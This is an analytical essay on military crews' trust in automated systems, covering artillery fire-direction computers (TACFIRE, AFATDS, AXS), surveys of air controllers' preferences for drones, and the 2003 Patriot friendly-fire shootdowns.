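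Colonel Hardy Stone, who managed TACFIRE for the Army's training command, wrote in the Field Artillery Journal (1981) that the system worked well and its equipment was "remarkably durable", but that it was "not a simple system". About 100 people from each division's artillery had to attend courses of four to eleven weeks, and a team of 14 instructors then spent three months with the unit. Stone's training figures are more convincing than his praise, because he was preparing gunners to receive TACFIRE and had no reason to exaggerate the burden.

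Brant (1986), in *Command and Control of the American Fire Support System*, a monograph for the Army's staff college, was more critical of TACFIRE's durability. If the shelter lost its air conditioning, the computer overheated and could lock up at as little as 75 degrees Fahrenheit (24 °C). Everyone then switched to voice radio. As many as 15 users might be calling for fire on one channel, and the strongest radio got through first, even if someone else had a more urgent target. TACFIRE did fail, so crews had reason to prepare for it, but voice radio had serious faults too.

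### Accepting the arithmetic and rejecting the choices

Brant thought the artillery had already solved the technical problem of gunnery. He wrote that the main difficulty was coordinating its fire with the commander's plan. If other gunners agreed, they would probably have accepted the computer's technical fire direction (the aiming) and resisted its tactical fire direction (the choice of targets and weapons).

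Captain John Petrik gave the most useful evidence on this in Field Artillery (1989), in a series about battalions training at the Army's National Training Center in the Californian desert. He called TACFIRE "a hostile, cumbersome system" with unforgiving software. Two complaints from gunners concerned its tactical decisions rather than its aiming. They commonly said it processed missions in the order they arrived, with no other visible priority, and they also said its tactical solutions were always inappropriate and often impossible to carry out.

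Battalions usually got round the problem by ignoring the computer's fire order. The fire direction officer chose how to attack the target and had his decision typed to the batteries as plain text, which Petrik compared to using an expensive computer as a teletype. The battery crews copied the text into the Battery Computer System, a separate machine that calculated the settings for the guns. A battalion could therefore rely on one computer's calculations after rejecting another's choice of how to attack the same target.

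That is good evidence that gunners distinguished between the two kinds of claim, but it comes from one officer, who did not count how many battalions behaved this way. The two functions also ran on different equipment, so some crews may simply have preferred the battery's machine to the troublesome one in the shelter.

Petrik put much of the blame on the users. TACFIRE could recommend a sensible fire order only if three sets of data were up to date. Staffs neglected to enter the boundaries and no-fire areas, batteries forgot to update the position and ammunition of each firing unit, and few people understood the commander's criteria for attacking targets, which had to change with every operation. A computer working from old ammunition counts and priorities will recommend shells that the batteries don't have and targets that no longer matter. An officer who stops following these recommendations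 is right that they are bad, but he may be wrong to blame the computer.

Working without the computer was often worse. Crews in the old manual centres kept firing charts, range protractors and tables of weapon effects. Those who claimed to be working manually in 1989 usually had only a carelessly kept situation map, and Petrik described the result as a "guess masquerading as a fire order". The most common cause of firing incidents in live exercises at the training centre was that nobody had checked the target's grid location. TACFIRE did most such checks for the officer when its data were current. Crews who bypassed the computer because they distrusted its choices also lost the checks it did well.

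Exercises may have encouraged the habit. Francis King, a retired artillery colonel, pointed out in a letter to the Field Artillery Journal that in an ordinary exercise without live shells, gunnery errors had no effect on the casualties that umpires awarded, so a fire direction centre could hurt its side only by being slow. When King and his colleagues instead had the simulated shells land where the crew's data would have sent them, both speed and precision improved. Under the old rules, a battalion that saved a minute by skipping the computer would have looked better even if its data were wrong.

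An unsigned StrategyPage article reports that troops in some exercises switched from their fire control computers to voice radio because the computers directed fire at targets that no longer mattered and not at new threats. The article doesn't identify any unit or exercise, so it adds little to Petrik beyond suggesting that the complaint continued after TACFIRE.

Some of the resistance also came from a disagreement over which officer should decide. In a TACFIRE battalion, the fire direction officer in the shelter made the final decision. Brant objected that this officer might not have the latest news of the fighting, whereas the fire support officer beside the infantry or tank commander did. He wanted the fire support officer to decide, and he welcomed AFATDS because it would make that possible. He also wanted more experienced gunners as company fire support officers, as the British had,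 whereas the Army gave that job to new lieutenants.

### How AFATDS turns a commander's orders into priorities

AFATDS answered the complaint about first come, first served. Colonel James Boatner, who managed the system for the Army's training command, explained in Field Artillery (2002) how it gives each mission a value from 0 to 100. The value depends on four things: the type of target, whether it is on a list of targets planned in advance, which unit is asking, and whether the target lies in an area that the commander is watching. The commander approves a weight for each. In Boatner's example the planned list has no weight, and the formula is

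mission value = 0.7 × target type + 0.2 × unit's priority + 0.1 × area

Suppose two requests for fire arrive together, and the software's other rules treat them alike. One is for fire on an enemy command post, reported by a unit without priority. The other is for fire on infantry attacking the task force that leads the advance. The scores in the first three rows below are invented.

| | Enemy command post | Infantry attacking the lead task force |
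|---|---|---|
| Target type | 100 | 40 |
| Unit's priority | 0 | 100 |
| Area | 0 | 100 |
| Mission value with weights of 70, 20 and 10 per cent | 70 | 58 |
| Mission value with weights of 30, 60 and 10 per cent | 30 | 82 |

With Boatner's weights, the computer correctly calculates that the command post comes first. A platoon leader in the lead task force, waiting for shells while the guns fire at something he cannot see, could still reasonably say that the computer got it wrong. The weights came from his own commander, or from whoever forgot to change them after the last operation, and with the second set he would get his shells first. When he trusts or distrusts the ranking, he is mostly judging the people who chose the weights and kept them up to date.

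The same settings govern which weapon is used. A commander can set a minimum mission value for each kind of weapon, so that a minor target does not use up scarce missiles. For each type of target, he can prescribe the shell and the number of rounds. He can also state the effect he wants, and the software searches its tables of weapon effects for a way to achieve it. He can forbid particular units to fire particular combinations of shell and fuze.

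The software also compares each target with the zones and restricted areas that the staff have entered, and adds a buffer for the effects of the weapon. The Army's guide recommended 300 metres for guns and rockets. If a mission breaks a limit, the software displays a warning and sends a clearance request to the unit that set the limit. In 2002, however, neither the symbol of a friendly unit on the map nor the line marking the forward edge of friendly troops triggered such a request. AFATDS would therefore not stop a mission that endangered soldiers visible on its screen unless the mission broke some other rule. The Army planned to add the missing check in a later version. Until then, crews who compared the target with friendly positions themselves were making a check that the software did not.

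Commanders can decide which missions a person must review. One of Boatner's rules would stop ordinary missions with a value below 50 and let more valuable ones continue automatically to the guns. At the 4th Infantry Division, the Army's first "digitized" division, people normally reviewed missions that needed clearance, missions the software recommended refusing, and some others, depending on their value. Boatner wanted such review to be the exception, because fire would arrive too late if every headquarters stopped every mission. He argued that consistent settings would make the results predictable, which would give commanders the confidence to intervene less.

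Human review of every mission was also the default setting in AFATDS. A unit whose log shows people approving each mission may therefore have distrusted the software, or may only have left the settings unchanged.

In a large simulated battle in 2001, the 4th Infantry Division used the software to force more human decisions. Its staff drew more than 400 restricted and no-fire areas around towns and protected sites, and its artillery commander, Colonel Charles Allen, doubled the recommended buffer for guns to 600 metres. Each time a mission touched one of these areas, a senior commander had to approve it after hearing from a military lawyer and a civil affairs officer. Some people objected that this slowed the guns too much, but Allen defended the approval process in Field Artillery. Several times the civil affairs officer knew that a town was empty or held only enemy troops before anyone had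 put that information into the computer, which made the decision to fire much easier.

The division also investigated why its shells had missed in an earlier exercise at the desert training centre. Lieutenant General Benjamin Griffin, its former commander, said in an interview for that issue that the guns were not always to blame. A tank's laser range finder located targets accurately at short distances but poorly at long ones, and drones were less accurate from certain angles. The crews kept using both devices but trained to fire adjusting rounds when relying on their locations. For the tank's laser, they also ran live-fire tests to find out where it was accurate enough to skip that step. Of all the artillery examples, this comes closest to trust that matches reliability, and achieving it took a series of these tests.

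### Why the charts came back

By about 2009 the US Army's Field Artillery School trusted AFATDS enough to start cutting back its lessons in manual gunnery. In *Field artillery back to emphasizing 'charts and darts'* (Sheftick, 2019), Colonel Samuel Saine, the school's assistant commandant, said it did so because the Army had improved AFATDS until crews could use it in every situation, and because it was much faster than a chart.

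When Gaylord met Koeber in 2011, computers worked out nearly all ranges and directions. Units still always kept a chart on hand, but used it almost only in training. Koeber called himself "the fallback guy". His battery commander said the skills of the fire direction centre were perishable and that ten years of unconventional wars had already weakened them.

Then electronic warfare shut down systems in Crimea and the rest of Ukraine, and cyberattacks disabled automated systems at civilian companies. Saine said these attacks "woke some people up". By July 2019 the school had spent a year putting manual work back into all its courses, from recruit training to the course for colonels about to take command. New fire direction specialists learned to plot on maps and do the mathematics by hand, and moved on to AFATDS only when their instructors were satisfied that they understood the basics. Field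 exercises now included breakdowns that made students switch from one method to the other. The Army also raised its standards for manual gunnery in units.

The instructors gave two reasons. One was that the infantry would still need fire if an enemy interfered with communications, satellite positioning or the computers themselves. The other, from Staff Sergeant Chad Payne, was that a soldier who did not understand the chart would not understand what the computer was doing for him. Saine said the school had found that manual training made soldiers and leaders generally more proficient. He gave no test results and was describing his own school's policy, but his claim is plausible, since someone who has worked out a few hundred ranges by hand is more likely to notice an absurd one.

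These instructors doubted that AFATDS would always be available, but none of them said that it calculated badly. A gunner can believe every figure on the screen and still want a chart in case the system stops working. Doubts about availability are also easier to support with evidence than doubts about accuracy.

Hand methods also produce errors. During the Second World War, before gunners had electronic computers, the US Army was worried enough about mistakes to commission a study from the Armored Medical Research Laboratory. *Study of Errors in Field Artillery Practice* (1944) set out to find the nature, source and size of errors in the field. Koeber thought the chart could be as accurate as the computer, but he was defending his own job, and his pin on the chart covered 30 metres of ground.

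Manual methods are also slower. The 4th Infantry Division's standard in 2002 was to fire within 59 seconds of finding a target, although it allowed longer close to friendly troops. The manual calculation that Koeber said took "less than a minute" could use up nearly all of that time before anyone had corrected for weather or moved a gun, whereas AFATDS needed only seconds. Thorough checking takes longer still. Brant described a Soviet battalion's procedure for an unexpected target, in which the chief of staff compared his aiming data with figures that the battalion commander and the batteries had worked out separately. The guns fired only after three or more such checks, and the whole process took several minutes.

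A manual check is also harder to use well when it is less reliable than the computer. Suppose the computer's data are wrong on one mission in 1,000, and a hurried crew with a chart are wrong on one in 50, independently of the computer. In 10,000 missions the two answers will disagree about 210 times, with the chart wrong about 200 times and the computer about ten. The crew will learn from experience that a disagreement nearly always means somebody has made a plotting mistake, and they may overlook the ten computer errors. To catch those, they have to go back to the original request and the map every time the answers differ, even after many false alarms.

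A quick check for gross errors avoids much of this burden. Petrik advised battalions to keep a range protractor and an accurate situation map at hand, so that an officer could see at a glance whether a target was within range and on the right side of a boundary. These tools could expose a grid reference with two digits swapped, which may put the shell kilometres off target, though they would not reveal that a gun's muzzle velocity was slightly low.

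### Replacing AFATDS

The Army is developing a successor to AFATDS, the Artillery Execution Suite or AXS. Kress and Castillo (2025), in *AFATDS Gets an Upgrade*, explain that AFATDS is a single large program, about 30 years old, which is slow to update. The developers hope to cut the training from 120 hours to 40 or fewer. In July 2024 they gave AXS to soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division who had never seen it and asked them, without formal guidance, to do tasks such as adding units and creating a target. The soldiers mostly managed, and suggested more than 40 changes, including alphabetical lists and clearer colours for targets on the map. One sergeant thought he would be "perfect" with it after two or three hours.

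Castillo helps manage the project, and the article appeared in an Army magazine, so it was likely to feature satisfied users. The test also measured whether soldiers could find their way around the program, not whether they would notice a wrong altitude or outdated priorities. Easier software should help staffs keep priorities current, because they are more likely to update settings they can find. But it could make operators more likely to miss a wrong altitude if those who need less training also know less about gunnery.

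AXS sent its first mission to a real rocket launcher in May 2025, at Fort Bragg, and the crew carried it out without firing a rocket. The request still passed through AFATDS, according to the U.S. Army's *Army's developing Artillery Execution Suite completes first end-to-end fires thread*. The developers were then still adding ballistic calculations and planned the first live cannon firing for early 2026.

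At Fort Carson, Colorado, one howitzer has since fired using AFATDS and another using AXS. In The Gazette's *Fort Carson starts testing new Army-wide communications system*, soldiers there said that AFATDS sometimes took 45 minutes to restart and could fail at many points. Such a delay is a strong reason for a battery to keep a chart operator in practice, because troops may be waiting for its fire. While both programs are in service, crews can also run the same mission through each and compare the settings before they fire, provided someone has read the target's altitude off the map separately for each.

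## Whether experience makes ground troops trust drones

Julia Macdonald and Jacquelyn Schneider asked several hundred people who direct or help with air strikes which aircraft they would want overhead. Most preferred one with a pilot on board when troops were in danger, and those who had worked more with drones were only slightly more favourable to them. Advocates of military machines often expect soldiers' doubts to fade with use. Armed drones allow a better test of this than the gunners' computers, because by 2014 some American air controllers had directed many drone strikes and others few or none. The gunners' computers changed over the years, and hardly anyone measured the gunners' attitudes along the way.

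People, not the drones, chose the targets. A crew near the war zone launches an MQ-1 Predator or the larger MQ-9 Reaper, then passes control by satellite to a crew in the United States. Defense News' *In the fight against ISIS, Predators and Reapers prove close-air support* describes a pilot who flies the aircraft and releases its weapons, and a sensor operator who works the cameras and the laser that guides a missile. The crew may suggest sending the missile through a roof or a wall, but the air controller decides. A controller who refuses a drone may therefore distrust the machine, the people flying it, or the arrangement that puts them thousands of kilometres away.

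### Wanting a pilot overhead

From 2014 to early 2015, Macdonald and Schneider surveyed about 450 controllers and joint fires observers, who assist controllers. They visited bases from California to North Carolina, contacted veterans' groups and controllers' social media sites, and included members of special operations forces (Schneider and Macdonald, 2016, *Views from the Ground on the A-10 Debate*). They used snowball sampling, in which participants refer the researchers to others they know.

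The respondents chose between a crewed aircraft and a drone in hypothetical situations that varied the danger to the aircrew, the troops, the mission and civilians. When the aircrew and the troops were both at high risk, 63 per cent wanted the crewed aircraft, according to the researchers' first article on drones, as quoted in the critique *Fuzzy Thinking about Drones* (Askonas and Howard, 2018). Another critique, *Trust, Troops, and Reapers* (Anderson, Blair and colleagues, 2018), reports that almost 90 per cent wanted it when the enemy was close and friendly fire was a serious risk. If the pilot was fairly safe in that second situation and the two situations were otherwise alike, danger to the pilot made about a quarter of the respondents stop asking for a crewed aircraft.

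In the form's space for explanations, people named a particular aircraft more than 100 times, though no question asked for one. Forty-eight per cent of these entries named the A-10, a slow, low-flying attack jet with a powerful gun, 13 per cent named the AC-130 gunship, and 9 per cent named armed drones. The entries came from people who felt strongly enough to volunteer an opinion, so they can't show how many controllers favoured the A-10. StrategyPage's *Morale* (2017), which gives the figure for drones, mistakenly treats them as a vote by everyone in the survey. The entries do suggest that having a pilot on board was not enough to win controllers' favour, since the F-15, a crewed fighter, got 1 per cent and nobody seems to have named the B-1, B-2 or B-52 bombers.

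In interviews, controllers said they wanted a "warm fuzzy", the reassurance of talking to a pilot who flew low enough to have "skin in the game" and whose main job was helping ground troops. One said "the guy in the seat is more important than the platform". Some pictured drone pilots as coffee-drinking gamers, cut off by distance from the soldiers below.

Ken Harbaugh, a former Navy pilot, and Jacob Wood, who had led a Marine sniper team, made a similar point in a newspaper article excerpted in MPR News' *Op-ed pick* (2014). They had come to appreciate drone crews, but "never once prayed that they be brave". A soldier who prays for a pilot's courage expects that at some point the pilot could save himself by leaving, and relies on the pilot's character to keep him there. This is moral trust rather than performance trust, and better cameras would do little to increase it.

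A pilot who comes in low under fire proves his commitment in a way that a remote pilot cannot, but shared danger can also keep pilots away from the soldiers who need them. One controller told the researchers that if aircrew are afraid, "they won't come", though they will do everything they can if they think they can manage it. Askonas and Howard use this remark to argue that a remote crew, which can ignore danger to the aircraft, can stay where a crewed aircraft might turn back. Howard had controlled both kinds of aircraft in Iraq, which gives his view some weight.

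Most of the danger to the A-10's pilots was also hypothetical, in that they would have faced it only against a better-armed enemy. Askonas and Howard note that insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had not shot down a single fixed-wing aircraft flying close air support. Barclay's Air Force release of January 2016, *From air to ground, RPAs partner with JTACs to accomplish mission objectives*, likewise quotes a description of the previous 15 years as "a permissive environment".

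### Believing in a drone without wanting one

Macdonald and Schneider asked whether controllers preferred crewed aircraft purely because of what each aircraft could do. The aircraft did differ in capability. A drone's pilot saw the battlefield through what people in the field called a "soda straw", in sharp detail but without the surroundings that would help him understand it. CNAS accepted that this narrow view could lead to friendly fire, and that there was no easy way to send a remote pilot as much information as a pilot in a cockpit takes in.

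To set some of these differences aside, the researchers asked controllers in interviews whether they would rather have ten remotely piloted A-10s or one with a pilot aboard. The controllers chose the one with a pilot. Askonas and Howard replied that a cavalryman in 1913 might have preferred one horse to ten horseless carriages. They have a point, since nobody interviewed had used a remotely piloted A-10, and its pilot would presumably still have had a narrow view of the ground. But guns and speed alone don't easily explain the controllers' choice.

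In *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, Macdonald and Schneider (2018) separate confidence from trust because a controller may be confident in a drone without trusting it with his platoon. They wanted to find out how much confidence it takes to produce trust, but could not. They thought the controllers' confidence in drones might not yet have been high enough.

They define trust as willingness to use a drone, but their survey recorded which aircraft people preferred. A controller who prefers a crewed aircraft may still be willing to use a Reaper if nothing else is available. The 63 and 90 per cent are the shares of people who put the drone second, and far fewer might have refused to use it.

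### What the tests of experience show

If controllers distrusted drones because they had little experience with them, those who had worked with drones more should have liked them better. Macdonald and Schneider tested this in several ways.

| Comparison | Effect on preference for drones |
|---|---|
| Service in Afghanistan or Iraq | No significant relation |
| Having controlled an armed drone in combat | No significant difference |
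| Above-average share of controls with drones | Small increase, p = .308 |
| Above-average contact with drone crews | About double, p = .1146 |

On average, drones flew only 20 per cent of the attacks or other missions that respondents had controlled. Respondents had spoken beforehand with the crews of crewed aircraft face to face 12 per cent of the time and by telephone 30 per cent of the time. For drone crews, the figures were 6 and 13 per cent.

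A p-value of .308 means that if experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 31 times in 100. Researchers usually call a result significant only when that figure is below 5 in 100. Experience could still have a modest effect, because a survey of this size can easily fail to detect one.

Suppose 30 out of 300 controllers with little drone experience prefer drones, and 20 out of 150 with a lot of it. The shares are 10 and 13.3 per cent, and the p-value comes out at about .308, as in the real survey. The margin of error on the difference of 3.3 points is

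1.96 × √(0.100 × 0.900 ÷ 300 + 0.133 × 0.867 ÷ 150) ≈ 0.064, or 6.4 percentage points

The data would then be compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 10, and a 10-point rise would double the support for drones. The researchers would need about 1,450 people in each group, several times as many as they had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 3.3 points. But even after a 10-point rise, four out of five experienced controllers would still not prefer drones. With these invented figures, the survey could not rule out that experience helps, but it would be evidence against the idea that experience alone removes the doubt.

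The result for contact with crews is the more promising of the two. The share who preferred drones and the share with no preference both doubled among people with more contact. The doubling was still not statistically significant, which suggests that few people were in either category to begin with. Controllers who already liked drones may also have made more effort to talk to the crews.

Anderson and colleagues objected, more basically, that standard comparisons of averages like these assume a random sample, while snowball sampling tends to recruit friends who think alike. Ten members of one unit who share an opinion are not ten independent pieces of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably greater than the p-values imply. Anderson and colleagues also asked to see the questionnaire and an analysis that allowed for several influences at once. The researchers' longer article, *Battlefield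 Responses to New Technologies*, appeared in the journal Security Studies in 2019.

Experience was measured roughly, as the share of a controller's attacks that drones had carried out. A controller who had directed two attacks, one of them by a drone, would score 50 per cent, while one who had directed 100 drone attacks out of 1,000 would score 10 per cent. The questions that Macdonald and Schneider report also measured only how much people had worked with drones, not how well the missions had gone. Someone who thinks trust should follow reliability would expect good missions to raise trust and bad ones to lower it. If those effects were equal, average trust would not change, even though experience mattered a great deal.

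Captain Jordan Kowalski flew Predators and Reapers for special operations forces and clearly loved the job. But in *The Future of Remotely Piloted Aircraft in Special Operations* (2017), he recalls many missions that he felt had failed because of poor equipment or the wrong weapons, and says this sometimes contributed to American deaths. The Reaper had a single radio for talking to aircraft and ground troops. It could scan five channels, but the crew could not hear the other four during a transmission on one. Ground teams also often had little idea how to use the aircraft.

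Drone crews also had little training, so a controller who thought less of them in 2014 may have judged them fairly. Anderson and colleagues, several of them drone pilots, cite Air Force data showing that since September 2001 Predator crews had received less than 4 per cent as much training time per flight hour as fighter crews.

### Unfamiliarity and friendly fire

Askonas and Howard had not seen the tests of experience when they wrote, and they suspected that most respondents had little experience with drones. Outside special operations, there were too few armed drones before about 2010 for most controllers to have used them, and the Marines still had none of their own in 2018. The 20 per cent average partly answers their doubt, but it could still reflect many people with no experience and a few with a great deal. The researchers could not separate special operations controllers, who had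 the most experience, from the rest because for security reasons they had not asked who belonged to those units.

Some respondents may also have had a stake in the answer. Anderson and colleagues report that about half of the Marines' controllers were aircrew of crewed aircraft. They also object to including fires observers, who cannot clear a drone to attack. That criticism is fair if the survey is meant to predict which aircraft a controller will use. It matters less for understanding how ground troops feel, because an observer is often as close to the explosion as anyone.

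Askonas and Howard argue that drones posed less risk of friendly fire than crewed aircraft, contrary to what the troops believed. They count one documented case of a drone hitting American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan, against dozens involving crewed aircraft. On 6 April 2011, in Helmand province, Afghanistan, a Predator killed Marine Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast after Marine commanders mistook them for Taliban. *Two U.S. Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Drone Strike* (Khan, 2011) describes how analysts in Indiana, watching the drone's video, typed that the figures were "friendlies" and a few seconds later that they could not tell who they were. The Marine officers and the drone's crew did not know about the analysts' doubts.

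Askonas and Howard note that four groups of people helped approve this strike, and say that such extra checks make friendly fire less likely. In Helmand the extra people did see a reason to hesitate, but those about to act never heard about it. Louis Tucker, a former Senate staff director and a Navy SEAL reservist, told the Los Angeles Times (*2 U.S. troops killed by ‘friendly fire’ in Afghanistan*, 2011) that people expect no mistakes "because it's automated". But the fatal mistake was a human one, made by Marines who misidentified other Marines.

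Comparing one friendly-fire case with dozens proves little unless we know how often each kind of aircraft attacked near American troops. Holland Michel (2020) calculates in *Unarmed and Dangerous* that before 2014 the Air Force's Predators and Reapers released at least 1,588 weapons in 42,986 flights. One friendly-fire case is therefore about one per 43,000 flights, or one per 1,600 weapons released. The rate per flight makes drones look much safer, but on most of those flights the drone only watched.

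Controllers favoured the A-10, but Air Force Times' *A-10 warplane tops list for friendly fire deaths* (2015) reported that it had killed ten American troops in four incidents since 2001, more than any other aircraft. The campaign group POGO, which wanted to save the A-10, replied in *Air Force Headquarters Declassified and Released Incomplete Data* that the Air Force had withheld the number of attack flights for those years, which is needed to compare rates between aircraft. Flight numbers were public for civilian casualties in Afghanistan from 2010 to 2014, when the A-10 caused 1.4 casualties per 100 attack flights and the B-1 bomber caused 6.6. Controllers presumably also called for the A-10 when the enemy was closest, and any aircraft would be more likely to hit friendly troops in those conditions.

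Counts by aircraft also miss some mistakes that start with a drone, because each strike is listed under the aircraft that carried it out. In September 2016, Reaper drones circled a Syrian base for two days, and the Americans wrongly concluded that the people there were Islamic State (ISIS) fighters. Jets then bombed the base and killed more than 60 Syrian soldiers. Holland Michel gives this as an example of the false confidence that long hours of drone video can create.

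### What demand at Raqqa proves

Anderson and colleagues proposed judging controllers by what they did. In the second half of 2017, local forces with American air support retook Raqqa, the ISIS capital in Syria. According to Anderson and colleagues, demand for Predator and Reaper drones there was endless even though other aircraft were available, which showed that controllers preferred drones rather than distrusted them.

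They also give figures from other battles. At Sirte in Libya, more than 70 per cent of Reaper strikes were danger close, some within 25 metres of friendly forces. At Manbij in Syria, drones fired more than 300 Hellfire missiles and carried out about 40 per cent of coalition strikes. Across the region, the drones' share of strikes rose from about 7 per cent in 2015 to 9 per cent in 2016, even as more fighter aircraft arrived. If controllers had used drones only because nothing better was available, that share should have levelled off or fallen.

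That is good evidence that controllers relied on drones when a mistake could easily have killed friendly troops, but weaker evidence that they trusted the drones. Anderson and colleagues say that a fighter's smallest usual bomb could kill friendly soldiers 30 metres from the target, whereas the Hellfire has a relatively small warhead. A controller might have called for a drone because only it had a suitable weapon, while wishing that an A-10 pilot could do the job.

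Clausen's *Raqqah liberated*, the Air Force's own account of the battle, supports part of the argument. Clausen reports that drone crews flew more than 44,000 hours and carried out about 20 per cent of the coalition's strikes, often very close to friendly forces. But Clausen quotes only members of the drone wing, and none of them mentions demand from controllers.

Drones' low share of weapons released does not prove that troops distrust them either. Holland Michel estimates that drones released about 13 per cent of the weapons that Air Force aircraft used over Syria and Afghanistan in 2015 and 2016. But a Reaper carries at most four Hellfires and two bombs, and its crew may spend a whole flight watching one house. To learn whether controllers prefer drones or crewed aircraft, researchers would need records of occasions when both were overhead with suitable weapons.

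The closest evidence in the debate comes from buddy lasing, in which a drone's crew hold a laser on the target while a bomb from another aircraft steers towards it. If the laser drifts, the bomb goes astray, so everyone on the ground depends on the remote crew's aim. Anderson and colleagues count more than 1,512 cases and conclude that controllers who had both aircraft available "chose both".

The friendly troops at Raqqa were mostly Syrian. At Kobani, earlier in the same war, American aircraft had struck close to Kurdish fighters without any American controllers on the front line. Unlike a controller lying beside allied troops, one who accepts a risk to them from somewhere safer may be in no more personal danger than the drone's pilot.

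A Marine who had fought in Sangin, the Afghan town near which Smith and Rast died, called having a Reaper overhead "the most important thing" and said his unit would not have succeeded without it. Marine units that had worked with Reapers asked for their own after returning home. Anderson and colleagues selected these examples to support their case, but the examples come from Marines who had risked their lives.

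Macdonald and Schneider published a reply to Askonas and Howard two months before the Raqqa argument appeared. They said they had studied why controllers held their opinions, not whether those opinions were correct, and had never suggested that pilots should risk their lives just to reassure troops. They called the survey a "snapshot" and accepted that drones might have won more trust since. Most controllers could easily have preferred crewed aircraft in 2014 and been glad of a Reaper at Raqqa three years later. Better training, the demands of city fighting and familiarity could each explain such a change, and strike counts can't be used to separate their effects.

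### Distance and automation

Macdonald and Schneider presented their findings as a warning about relations between people and machines. Anderson and colleagues objected that a controller talking to a Reaper's pilot is working with another person, just as he is with a fighter pilot. The table separates two things that the word "unmanned" covers.

| Aircraft | Does a person judge the attack? | Does that person share the danger? |
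|---|---|---|
| A-10 with a pilot on board | Yes | Yes, if the enemy can reach it |
| Reaper with a crew in the United States | Yes | No |
| Short-range drone with a pilot near the front | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that chooses its own target | No | No |

The survey compared aircraft like those in the first two rows, which differ in how much danger the pilot faces and what the pilot can see, so it measured distrust of remote piloting at least as much as distrust of automation. Controllers might distrust a drone that chose its own targets even more, because they would have no pilot to talk to. Or, because they wouldn't expect courage from software, they might judge the drone purely on its record.

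Later research has studied other people and other technology. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, reports an October 2023 experiment on AI in strategic decisions, with officers at American war colleges as participants. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* still treats the controller survey as a benchmark, but notes that drone operators dispute it.

The war in Ukraine has put many more soldiers in the situation described in the third row. Drones first became notorious in eastern Ukraine as artillery spotters. In August 2014, a small camera drone appeared over a Ukrainian convoy, and precise shellfire then destroyed more than 200 vehicles. By the later stages of the full-scale war, according to Foreign Affairs, both armies depended on small infantry units supported by tanks, artillery and drones, and cheap short-range drones had proved highly effective. Their effectiveness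 is a reason to trust them, but it doesn't show whether infantry would rather have drone support than artillery fire.

The pilot of a short-range drone has to work fairly near the front and may belong to the unit he supports. If shared danger builds trust, infantry should trust him more than an equally skilled pilot in a distant city. Comparing how much infantry trust each pilot would test the controllers' explanation better than asking controllers to imagine a remotely piloted A-10.

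## When crews trusted the machine too much or too little

Air-defence crews sometimes have a minute or less to accept or reject a machine's judgement, so their accidents can show the effects of pressure. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at both aircraft and other missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft while responding to missile attacks that were not happening. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its crew believed that a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing. Writers on automation usually treat the Patriot accidents as cases of too much trust in a machine and the *Vincennes* as a case of too little, but the investigations support the first description better than the second.

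### One minute to judge the Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait from a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, gives this sequence:

1. The Tornado began its descent. A Patriot crew nearby were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles.
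2. The descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The symbol for one appeared on the crew's screen, coming straight at them.
3. The battery sent out an electronic challenge known as identification friend or foe (IFF). A friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but no answer came.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. The missile killed both men in the Tornado.

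The evidence on the screen was weaker than it looked. The computer's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, which the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could not check a second, unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft were using because nobody had loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached their headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture.

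Patriot crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. They had practised recognising generic threats but not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if this crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

They made an error of commission, but they did not overrule good evidence. Almost all their evidence came from the machine, and both their training and their rules favoured firing.

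### How a safeguard fired a missile

Two days later, according to *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile. Nobody was hurt. The pilot was presumably reacting to his aircraft's warning of the lock-on, so he may also have trusted an alarm too readily.

Commanders now wanted a second look before any Patriot launch. They tried to get one by keeping the batteries in automatic mode but having crews put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. This account comes from *Patriot Wars* by Hawley (2017), an Army engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s and later studied the accidents for the Army.

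In early April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director, an officer at battalion headquarters, ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker to look for the missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and killed the pilot.

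Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot in the rush. The standby setting was supposed to add a human decision, but it worked only if the person giving the order remembered what the machine would do next.

Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* repeats a different account, from a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, in which Patriot recommended firing and the operator approved "without independent scrutiny" of the information he had. If so, the operator decided to fire too easily, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to fire at all. Hawley's account probably deserves more weight because it is more detailed and he discussed the accidents with members of the Army's investigating team, although he published it almost 14 years later. More sceptical operators might have prevented the accident as the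 2019 report describes it, but in Hawley's account the director needed a plain reminder that "ready" meant "fire".

### What the crews had learned to believe

Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode it fires only when an operator authorises it, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley, the engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. There were few friendly objects at that height for Safeguard to hit by mistake, and in a nuclear war its owners would have accepted almost any risk. Patriot operates lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft.

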